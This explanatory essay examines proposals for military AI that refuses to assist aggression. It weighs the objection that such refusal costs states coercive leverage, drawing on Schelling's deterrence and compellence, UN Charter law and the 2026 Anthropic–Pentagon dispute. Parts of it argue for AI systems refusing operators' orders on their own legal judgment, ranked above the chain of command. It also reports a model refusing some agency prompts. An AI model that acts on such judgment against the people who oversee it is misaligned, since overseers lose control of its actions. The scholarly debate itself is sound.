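# Military AI that refuses aggression and the loss of coercive leverage

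## What it means for military AI to refuse aggression, and the leverage objection

A military AI system with an anti-aggression constraint is built to refuse to help carry out aggression while still helping with lawful defence. Aggression here means a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the Charter of the United Nations. The two main grounds for using force under the Charter are self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. No military has publicly fielded a system with such a constraint.

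One objection to military AI that refuses aggression is that a state whose forces will not attack may be unable to make a credible threat to attack. States sometimes get their way by threatening force. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word compellence for threats meant to make another party do something, stop something or give something up.

### How armed forces use AI, and why a refusal would matter

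Most military AI is not a weapon. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that militaries worldwide are building AI into intelligence gathering, surveillance, reconnaissance, targeting, logistics and decision support. General-purpose language models, the kind behind public chatbots, now do some of this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US military uses the company's model, Claude, for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

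The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, wants much more. In its January strategy memorandum, the department ordered a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project is to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models.

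Autonomous weapons are a narrower class. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the department's definition of them as systems that, once a person has activated them, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department's rules require room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a commander can satisfy that by deciding when and where to deploy the weapon, without approving each shot. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be running Claude or any other leading model inside such a weapon. However, Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A refusal by today's models would therefore affect military planning well before it affected weapons, and an anti-aggression constraint would have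 to judge operations like that one.

Armies have always depended on people, who sometimes refuse orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis, which probably averted something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The group's earlier *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains that automation threatens this check because even a dictator depends on other people to carry out orders, but a ruler who replaces them with systems loyal to one person no longer does. The legal scholars Grimal and Pollard consider giving machines the same ability to refuse, so that a future robot might reject an order that is manifestly unlawful or breaches the rules of engagement.

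Soldiers are an imperfect parallel, though, because an anti-aggression constraint requires more of a machine than armies require of most soldiers. According to an opinion column in the Deccan Herald, a pilot should drop the bomb as instructed, but a platoon leader should refuse an order to shoot a prisoner. The column argues that service members often lack the information to judge whether an order is lawful, and that when time is short their first impulse must be to obey. Shooting a prisoner is obviously a crime, but whether a war is lawful depends on who attacked whom, what the Security Council has resolved, and intelligence that a lieutenant never sees. A planning system at headquarters might have much more information than a lieutenant, but its operators would choose what to show it.

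### Three strengths of refusal

Suppose a state wants its neighbour to hand over an island, and has no legal ground for using force to get it.

Under the weakest constraint, the system would refuse only to carry out the attack. It would not fly the drones, assign targets during the landing or run the cyber operation that opens the assault, though it might already have helped the staff draw up the plan. Under a stronger constraint, it would also refuse to help with planning, so it would not prepare target lists or shipping schedules, or simulate landings. Under the strongest, it would also refuse to help threaten an attack. For example, it would not help an official word an ultimatum or choose the naval exercise most likely to frighten the neighbour.

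The loss of leverage is not proportional to the strength of the refusal. If an AI won't help word an ultimatum but the state's forces can still attack, the state loses almost no leverage, because an official can write the ultimatum instead. Refusing to carry out the attack does endanger leverage, because the attack is what the state threatens. Even then, the loss depends largely on how much of the attack relies on AI. If human crews can take the island without it, the neighbour has about as much to fear as before. Staff officers can also plan without AI, as they did for centuries, though more slowly and perhaps less well.

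A plan to seize an island looks much like a plan to retake it after someone else's invasion, and the same shipping schedule may serve both. A system that refuses to plan aggression therefore has to judge a plan's purpose. It will sometimes misjudge it, and will probably both refuse some defensive work and help with some aggression labeled as defense.

### The nearest proposals

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the closest in spirit of the better-known proposals, though none matches this description exactly. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, and should refuse illegal actions. The article defines agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint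 "AI henchmen", and expect a government staffed largely by henchmen to be more prone to abuse and tyranny.

Two of their arguments also apply to military AI. Earlier legal scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, which makes a much broader duty feasible. They also note that liability after the fact is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity doctrines often protect both officials and the state. Building refusal into the AI avoids relying on a successful lawsuit afterward.

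The laws they put first, however, are core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An invasion can breach the UN Charter while the invading state's own law permits or even commands it. A system that followed only domestic law would then help with the invasion. To make law-following AI refuse aggression, somebody has to add the international rules on the use of force to the list and decide whose reading of them the system should apply.

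To prevent coups, Forethought recommends that developers write rules into their model specifications (the documents that describe how a model should behave) and government contracts requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist a coup. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. In one of its scenarios, officials under pressure from a rival power buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should prevail, so the robots obey some illegal orders. A constraint against starting foreign wars would fail in the same way if it did not rank above the chain of command.

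Forethought's later policy paper notes that no specific regulation covers general-purpose AI in the US military, although such systems could eventually command whole battalions. It also concedes that rules of this sort may slow adoption, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. That comes close to the worry about leverage, but the paper is concerned with capability in general and does not go into threats.

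The only text that names aggression outright is the Defense AI and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese draft that an expert group circulated for comment in 2022. The first of its fifteen principles is that military AI should serve national defence and that its application to aggression "should be opposed". Other principles would forbid lethal autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control. The draft is not Chinese state policy. It does not define aggression or specify who decides what counts as aggression, which matters because governments that start wars usually describe them as defensive. It is also addressed to people and does not propose that the AI itself should refuse.

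### What a supplier has actually restricted

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what limits a leading AI company has tried to place on a military customer and how that customer responded. Neither of the disputed limits concerned aggression.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the department's work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

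Amodei defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Fully autonomous weapons, he said, may prove critical to national defence, but current models are not reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. A government planning an unlawful invasion with human-supervised weapons would have breached neither restriction. The dispute came closest to the question of refusing aggression when an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in one operation. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

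The court described the restrictions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The record does include a minor, civilian case in which the software itself refused. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

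The department's January memorandum called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause bars suppliers from adding limits beyond those already set by law. Read literally, it does not permit aggression, which is unlawful under the UN Charter. But the memorandum does not specify which body of law counts, and in practice the clause lets the department judge what is lawful. A model's refusal to assist aggression could therefore be consistent with the clause's wording and still lead to a dispute with the department over who makes that judgment.

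Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. When it did not, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

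The courts have split. In August the district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute, 2–1. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged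 a rehearing likely based on three earlier cases.

Anthropic's best factual point in San Francisco was that it cannot access a model once the department is running it. That would do little to defend an anti-aggression constraint, because a trained refusal is already in the model when it is delivered. The appeals court's worry about models that stop in the middle of an operation applies much more to such a refusal. The department also tests new models before it uses them, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors. A supplier that insisted on an anti-aggression constraint could lose the contract, so an American one would probably have to come from Congress or the department itself.

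### The leverage objection

Work on refusing AI and scholarship on compellence seem hardly to have met. O'Keefe and colleagues are concerned with lawless agents and abuses of government power, Forethought mostly with coups. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, do deal with the decision to go to war, but they examine the opposite fear, that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent by making them cheaper to start. The objection from lost leverage, put step by step, runs like this:

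1. A state gains concessions because others fear it may start or widen the use of force.
2. A force that depends on refusing AI cannot credibly threaten to do so.
3. Nothing else replaces those concessions.
4. Rivals keep their own threats.

So the constrained state is worse off than it would be without the constraint.

The first step could be true but matter little if threats of this kind seldom work. The argument depends most on the second step, which holds only if the attack depends on the AI, the AI refuses even a direct order, the target knows it will refuse, and the threatened act is aggression. A threat to widen a war that the other side began may be lawful defence, which a constrained system would help carry out. On the third step, money, trade and alliances also win concessions, though perhaps not the same ones. The fourth step fails if rivals accept the same constraint, but each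 side would then want a way to check that the other's systems really do refuse.

Blanchard and Taddeo examine the fear that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. If they do, they should also make threats of war more credible. The objection would then be stronger, because a state that renounced using these weapons to start wars would give up more leverage than today's armies have.

One can accept every step of the objection and still deny that its conclusion counts against the constraint. No state should have leverage that comes from a readiness to commit aggression, and the UN Charter forbids threatening unlawful force as well as using it. If the only way to get the island is to frighten its owner with the threat of an illegal invasion, then the constraint is working as intended when the owner keeps the island.

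That argument is hard to answer in the case of the island. It is harder to accept where one state's unlawful threat was keeping a rival's in check, or where the demand behind the threat was decent, for instance that a government stop massacring its own people. Losing the leverage might then harm people who never threatened anyone.

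## Deterrence and compellence in Schelling's sense

Schelling's terms are more precise than "leverage." He distinguished coercion from simply taking things by force, and divided coercion into deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, and compellence, which makes someone act. An anti-aggression constraint would affect all three differently, so both the distinctions and the cases where they blur matter.

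### Taking a thing and getting someone to hand it over

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), starts with the difference between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Taking it is brute force. A state that seizes its neighbour's island with troops only needs to be stronger there, and doesn't need the neighbour to decide anything. In coercion, the state threatens harm that the neighbour can choose to avoid by giving way. The harm must be avoidable, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does gains nothing by complying.

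Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while a threat succeeds best when the state never has to carry it out. Brute force can expel, seize or destroy, but it can't produce anything that needs the other side's cooperation, such as a signature on a treaty or an order to an allied militia to stop fighting. Schelling illustrates this with unarmed combat. A blow can knock a man out, but making him walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he comes along.

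Coercion also requires a bargain that both sides could accept. The target has to prefer giving way to suffering the threatened harm, and the coercer has to want compliance more than it wants to do the harm. Schelling observes that if each side wanted only to ruin the other, they would simply hurt each other.

The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's account, American forces used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided Comanche villages to make the inhabitants behave. The victims' losses might have looked much the same in both cases.

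Armed forces don't always use Schelling's terms as he did. In *Coercion Theory*, an essay for military readers, Biddle complains that American joint doctrine divides the use of force into "annihilation" and "erosion", which match brute force and coercion only roughly. A draft revision of the doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force. Even Treverton's *Framing Compellent Strategies* (2000), a specialist study for the Pentagon, uses compellence and coercion more or less interchangeably. Anyone who wrote a constraint for military AI in these terms would have to define each one.

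### Waiting for the other side, or moving first

The book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, divides coercion into deterrence, which uses threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, which uses threats meant to make an adversary act. Schelling chose the word "compellence" because "coercion" already covered both, "intimidation" did not point to any particular behaviour, and "compulsive", the adjective for "compulsion", had come to mean something else.

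The basic difference between deterrence and compellence is who has to move first. An army that wants to deter an advance can burn the bridge behind it and wait. The enemy must then decide whether to attack troops who can't retreat. An army that wants to make the enemy withdraw has to act first. In Schelling's example, it sets fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows towards the enemy. In his car example, a driver who parks across a road only has to stay there. Anyone who threatens a collision to make that driver move has to approach too fast to stop, and hope the driver gets out of the way in time.

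A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand for decades, and the deterring side would be happy if it did. A threat meant to make someone leave needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Schelling points out that it is useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month, because the bombing would come before the deadline.

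Compellent demands are also harder to make clear than deterrent ones. "Go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" needs no further detail. During the Cold War, the Western garrison's position in West Berlin made clear what it would resist. If it had marched into East Berlin to make Soviet forces give way, nobody could have told from its movements where it meant to stop. The target of a compellent demand also has to believe that the coercer will not follow it with another.

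Complying with a compellent threat is also more embarrassing than complying with a deterrent one. China did not have to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island near its coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's rival Chinese government, because it could keep saying that it would take the island later. The Soviet Union could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling saw that a coercer therefore has to trade off making its demand clear against letting the other side save face. When President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965, the press criticised him for not spelling out his aims, but a vague or private demand may be easier to obey because fewer people can see the target obeying it.

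A deterrer promises punishment *if* the adversary acts, whereas a compeller often has to inflict it *until* the adversary acts, because starting an action is often the only way to become committed to it. This limits what a compeller can threaten. A deterrent can be far out of proportion to what it protects, since nobody has to suffer it if it works. A compeller that is already applying pressure must be able to bear it for as long as the target holds out, and must also be able to stop it, or the target has no reason to give in.

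A demand to stop something already under way, such as an occupation or support for insurgents, has features of both deterrence and compellence. Schelling gives it "some of the character of a compellent threat", because the adversary has to change course and the coercer may have to act first. It is sometimes easier to specify how much compliance is enough with this kind of demand, because the coercer can insist that the activity not continue "at all".

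### The ultimatum, the blockade and the limited strike

An ultimatum, a demand with a deadline and a stated penalty, is compellence in words alone. Schelling thought compellence required a deadline. Sechser (2011) disagrees in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. He notes that leaders seldom set explicit deadlines because they like to keep their options open in a crisis, and that whether a deadline makes a threat more effective should be tested against cases. In his view, an ultimatum is one of several ways to compel, and not a very common one.

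In July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a list of harsh demands and gave it 48 hours to accept them. In Sechser's reading, Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would refuse, which would give them a public justification for war. If so, the ultimatum was compellent only in form, and no concession would have satisfied a government that wanted to fight. In that case, an AI that refused to plan the invasion would have deprived Austria-Hungary of a war but of hardly any leverage, because its leaders were not seeking a concession.

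Sechser mentions two other kinds of insincere threat. Some leaders bluff in the hope of an easy win, and others intend to attack however the target responds, as some scholars believe the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003. He keeps all of these threats in his data because insincerity that looks obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious to the target.

In a blockade, the coercer acts at once but the harm comes slowly. The eventual damage depends as much on the stubbornness of the blockaded side as on the persistence of the blockader. Schelling compares it to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of dragging the tenant out. President Truman used a similar tactic in June 1945, after French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and warned their own allies not to dislodge them. He cut off American supplies to the French army, which depended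 entirely on them, until it withdrew.

The blockade of Cuba in October 1962 shows why Schelling liked compellent threats that leave the next move to the opponent. The United States had warned the Soviet Union not to put missiles on the island, but the warning failed. Once the missiles had arrived, the next move was up to President Kennedy. A blockade could not remove them, but it put ships where Soviet captains had to choose between turning round and a confrontation, and the US Navy could then wait. Schelling thought Kennedy was lucky to find a compellent threat with some of the static qualities of a deterrent one.

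A limited strike does immediate damage, but it coerces through the target's fear of more. Treverton ranks the instruments of influence by how much harm they threaten or do, and places limited strikes next to brute force at the violent end. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at sites in Sudan and Afghanistan to make terrorist groups stop attacking Americans. The missiles destroyed their targets, but Treverton doubts that the groups lost anything they valued highly. Treverton also suggests that small strikes can make the attacker look as if it wants a way out.

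Journalists and governments often call such strikes deterrent. In August 2013, when an American-led strike on Syria over its government's use of chemical weapons seemed certain, the *Washington Post* described it as a deterrent against further atrocities. Moller (2013), in *So Which Is It?*, objected that this misused the word. Schelling offers the newspaper some support, since he allows that a reprisal can discourage the next offence by making the last one a net loss. But if the aim was to change how Syria's government was fighting a war already under way, Washington had to act first and keep up the threat until the behaviour changed, as compellence requires.

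A state whose AI would refuse to attack can still bluff by issuing an ultimatum and hoping that nobody tests it. It can't bluff with a blockade or a strike, because both require its forces to act at the outset.

### Why scholars think compellence is harder

Most scholars hold that making someone act is harder than keeping someone from acting, and Sechser collects four reasons. The first, from Schelling, is that the side that makes a compellent threat has to make the first move. Until it does, it can usually still back out, so the target may doubt that the move will ever come.

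According to Sechser's summary, Posen (1996) adds in *Military Responses to Refugee Disasters* that a state that gives in to a compellent threat invites further demands, while one that heeds a deterrent threat does not. The neighbour that surrenders one island has shown that threats work on it, and it may have other islands. The political scientist Robert Art emphasises humiliation, writing that compellence "more directly engages the passions of the target state". The last reason is psychological, since people in experiments run greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The target of a compellent threat usually has to give up something it has, while the target of a deterrent threat usually has to forgo something it merely wants.

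Schelling's reason concerns whether the target believes the threat, while the other three concern what a target that does believe it would lose by giving in. If the coercer's AI were known to refuse aggression, the threat would be harder to believe, but the other three reasons would not change. The refusal would therefore put at risk leverage that was already hard to use.

The ranking is easier to argue for than to measure. Weiss (2025), in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%, and Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that even strong states prevail only about a third of the time. Nobody can produce a matching figure for deterrence, because when it works nothing happens. Treverton says nobody can be sure whether the Cold War superpowers deterred each other from a nuclear attack or never meant to launch one. Scholars have also studied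 compellence far less than deterrence. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, compared with four with "compellence" or "compellent".

Loss aversion has a further complication. It favours whoever feels that the disputed thing is already theirs, and in many disputes both sides do.

### When the two sides disagree about the status quo

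Schelling's examples, such as his line in the dirt, mostly assume that everyone agrees on the starting position. Scholars who tried to count real cases found that the parties often disagreed about what the starting position was.

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, tested a theory of extended deterrence, meaning threats to protect a third party, on 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. They found that deterrence tended to succeed where the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting and a favourable local balance of forces. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed this collection and a revised version and concluded that Huth and Russett had misclassified many of the cases. They relabelled eight as compellence, including Britain's success in making Turkey withdraw from Taba in 1906 and the American failure to make North Vietnam stop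 supporting the Viet Cong in 1964–65.

Lebow and Stein's most awkward example is Taiwan. In the 1950s the United States threatened China with war if it attacked the island, the seat of Chiang's government. To Americans this was plainly deterrence, since they wanted China to leave Taiwan alone. Sechser reports that Lebow and Stein replied that the threats were compellent from China's side, because they were meant to make China accept "an otherwise unnatural division of its country". They made the same argument about Panama in 1903, when the United States threatened Colombia to stop it from crushing a revolt in what was then Colombian territory. Colombia had only to hold back its troops, but doing so meant losing a province.

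Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected the charge. They argued that several of the relabelled cases involved deterrence as well as compellence, as did the 1954–55 crisis over China's offshore islands. They had used "attacker" to mean only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat in a given sequence. They intended no moral judgement and conceded that "initiator" might have been a better word.

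The dispute over labels also affected the results. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains that challengers who press on against a credible threat tend to want the prize badly, so even credible threats often fail once a crisis has begun. Lebow and Stein in essence dropped the cases with less credible threats, which should therefore raise the failure rate among the rest.

Huth and Russett are right that researchers need a rule that doesn't depend on whose history they find more persuasive, but Lebow and Stein are right about how the target is likely to behave. If Beijing saw a lost province where Washington saw a border, then humiliation and loss aversion would have pushed Beijing to resist a threat that Washington thought easy to obey. Lebow and Stein also note that the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba partly to deter an American invasion, so in the Cuban missile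 crisis Washington was compelling Moscow to remove what Moscow regarded as a deterrent.

### A material baseline, and what it does with a fait accompli

Sechser classifies threats by who holds what, regardless of what each side thinks it is owed. In his dataset of 210 episodes, a threat is compellent if it demands a change in the material situation and deterrent if it aims to keep the situation as it is. By this rule, the American threats over Taiwan were deterrent, because Beijing did not hold the island and could comply by doing nothing.

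Sechser applies the rule strictly. In 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because Washington had already approved the crossing and would have had to reverse that decision. Sechser excludes it because no American troops had yet crossed. Treverton, by contrast, describes American efforts to prevent an Indian nuclear test in the late 1990s as turning from deterrence into compellence once India's intention to test had hardened, though outsiders saw the change only in hindsight. Sechser's rule is cruder, but observers can apply it as events unfold.

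One uncomfortable result of the rule is that threats a state makes to keep something it has just seized do not count as compellent. In 1996 Greeks and Turks took turns planting flags on an uninhabited Aegean islet, which Greeks call Imia and Turks Kardak, and each side warned the other to drop its claim. Sechser excludes these warnings because they were attempts to protect a new status quo. The flag was already up, and the other side could comply by doing nothing.

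In a fait accompli, a state seizes something by brute force before the owner can respond. The seizer then digs in and waits like any other deterrer, and the owner faces all the difficulties of compellence. The owner has to move first, set a time limit, keep up the pressure and demand a retreat that everyone will see. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition had to make the compellent demand. In Treverton's account, the coalition's threats failed and its armies then forced Iraq out.

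The owner does have one advantage over most compellers. Schelling observes that a defender's demands may be "clearly defined by the original boundaries", so it is obvious how far the other side must withdraw. Iraq, for example, had to withdraw behind Kuwait's border. This advantage weakens with time because, as Treverton notes, a long-standing status quo acquires a certain legitimacy. Sechser's baseline does not account for the age of the status quo, and he says it implies no judgement about rightful ownership.

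A deterrent threat is therefore not always defensive. Iraq's threat against anyone who tried to retake Kuwait was deterrent, but it protected what Iraq had gained by invading. The coalition's demand that Iraq withdraw was compellent, but the coalition made it on Kuwait's behalf and with the Security Council's authorisation. American usage encourages the confusion. Schelling complained in 1966 that Americans had come to say "defense" when they meant "military".

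Designers of an anti-aggression constraint therefore cannot just train a system to help with deterrent threats and refuse compellent ones, even though a machine can recognise the form of a threat much more easily than the history behind it. Suppose the state in the earlier example has seized its neighbour's island overnight with human crews. It asks its AI to help word a warning that any approaching ship will be sunk, and the neighbour asks a similar system to help draft a demand that the invaders leave by Friday. Systems trained to sort threats by form would help the invader keep the island and refuse to help the owner recover it.

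## Which threats the refusal would remove and which would survive

The invader's warning and the owner's demand differ in law because the owner may use force to recover the island but the invader may not use force to keep it, regardless of who has to move first. A constraint against aggression is based on this difference, so its effect on a state's threats depends on which threats the law allows.

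### The law on threats

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council can also order or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 42 lists "demonstrations" and "blockade" among the means, so the Charter provides for the Council to put military pressure on governments as well as to fight them.

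The Charter does not define a threat. In an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. A state may not threaten force "to secure territory from another State", for example, or to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Advisory opinions are not binding, but no government that addressed the Court disputed the rule, including several that had nuclear weapons and defended deterrence.

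This rule applies regardless of who has to move first. "Follow or not follow" covers both a compellent demand that a neighbour leave an alliance and a deterrent warning not to join one.

The rule also conflicts with Schelling's point that a deterrent can be far out of proportion to what it protects. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. A threat to destroy a neighbour's capital over a border skirmish is therefore unlawful, however well it deters. The Court did not find that nuclear retaliation would always fail this test.

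Threats can breach the UN Charter without being aggression. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, approved in 1974 as Resolution 3314, defines aggression as a use of armed force. Its examples include invasion, occupation, annexation, bombardment, blockade, attacks on another state's forces and the sending of armed bands. The list doesn't include threats, but it is not exhaustive, and the Security Council can treat other acts as aggression or decide that an incident was not grave enough to count. The Assembly meant the definition to guide the Council. According to a UN commentary also titled *Definition of Aggression*, the Council has rarely if ever used it that way, although the International Court of Justice has referred to it.

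A system built to refuse only aggression could help word an unlawful ultimatum without breaking its rule. It would affect the threat only by refusing to carry out the attack.

### Four threats

Whether a threat is lawful and whether it is deterrent or compellent are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The force threatened would be lawful | The force threatened would be unlawful |
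|---|---|---|
| **Deterrent** | "If you attack our ally, we will help defend it." The AI would help carry this out. | "We have taken Estonia. If you come to its aid, we will attack you." The AI would refuse. |
| **Compellent** | "Leave Kuwait by 15 January, or we will drive you out." The AI would help carry this out. | "Give us the island, or we will invade." The AI would refuse. |

Threats to defend an ally would survive the refusal. NATO members have promised to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. When they threaten to fight for Estonia, a fellow member, they threaten to do what Article 51 of the UN Charter permits, and a constrained AI would help them plan and carry out that defence. Most of what governments call deterrence, including the defence of their own borders, is of this kind. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first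 when it expects an attack, since Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". An ordinary deterrent threat doesn't depend on the answer, because the threatened force would come only after the other side had attacked.

**Making Iraq leave Kuwait.** Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council demanded that it withdraw the same day. On 29 November the UN Security Council (1990) adopted Resolution 678, which has all the parts of an ultimatum. The Council demanded that Iraq comply fully with the earlier resolutions and gave it until 15 January 1991, 47 days that the Council called "a pause of goodwill". If Iraq had not complied by then, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce the resolutions. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

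Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and the American-led coalition drove its army out between mid-January and the end of February. The threat's failure did not change the legal position. An American system with an anti-aggression constraint could have helped draft the demand, organise the build-up in Saudi Arabia and fight the campaign, because expelling Iraq was not aggression.

The Council seldom issues such ultimatums, partly because any of its five permanent members can veto one. But it authorised force against Haiti's military rulers in 1994, and they agreed to step down while American aircraft were on their way. Sechser counts the American threat as a success.

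A victim of an attack doesn't need the Council's permission to make a compellent threat. Under Article 51, Kuwait and any state it asked for help could have told Iraq to leave or be driven out. The same applies to a government that orders an invader to withdraw during a war.

The force behind such a demand still has to be proportionate. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union threatened them to make them stop. If Egypt had asked for help, Moscow could lawfully have helped defend it. But Sechser notes that the Soviet threat could plausibly be read as nuclear. A nuclear strike on London or Paris would have been very hard to justify as proportionate, so a constrained system could have helped Moscow threaten to defend Egypt, but not threaten a nuclear strike on either city.

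**Protecting a conquest.** In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) built a survey experiment around a crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Vladimir Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

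NATO can comply by doing nothing, so the threat is deterrent under Sechser's rule. It is also unlawful, because Russia would be attacking states for lawfully helping Estonia defend itself. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same two researchers, says that such a threat could aim either to deter NATO from intervening or to compel its members to abandon their commitment to Estonia. A constrained AI would refuse to carry out the threat in either case.

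The system should also refuse to help the Russian troops hold Estonia, even if its operators call this defence. The UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes any military occupation, "however temporary", that results from an invasion, so the aggression continues as long as the troops stay.

Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new position, but India fought instead.

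A deterrent threat can be unlawful even when the state making it is not protecting conquered territory. In December 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine while demanding a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO. Russia denied that it planned to invade, so it was debatable whether the build-up was a threat. If it was, it was meant to stop a state from following a political path, which is one of the Court's examples of an unlawful threat.

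**Demanding the island.** Threatening to invade unless the neighbour hands over its island is plainly unlawful, and the leverage objection is mostly about this threat. The Soviet Union made compellent threats against Finland and the Baltic states in 1939, six years before the Charter was signed. A state that used such threats to take territory today would be threatening aggression. A constrained system would refuse to carry out the invasion, and a neighbour that knew the invasion depended on the system would have little reason to give up the island.

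The state might also land troops at night without making a demand first. North Korea invaded the South in 1950 without first making a coercive demand. An anti-aggression constraint most directly prevents this kind of brute force. The state would lose the ability to conquer its neighbours, which is different from losing coercive leverage.

### The quarantine of Cuba

In mid-October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval "quarantine" to stop further offensive weapons from reaching the island. Five days later his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and made what Sechser describes as the most explicit American threat of the crisis. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,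 agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

The quarantine and the threat were both compellent, but whether they were lawful is much less clear. Nobody had attacked the United States. Cuba had agreed to take the missiles, and the International Court of Justice has held that the only limits on a sovereign state's level of armaments are those it has accepted. The Security Council had not authorised force, and the Soviet Union could veto any attempt to do so. Kennedy's government avoided the word "blockade", which traditionally meant an act of war. Resolution 3314 later listed the blockade of a state's ports or coasts as an act of aggression.

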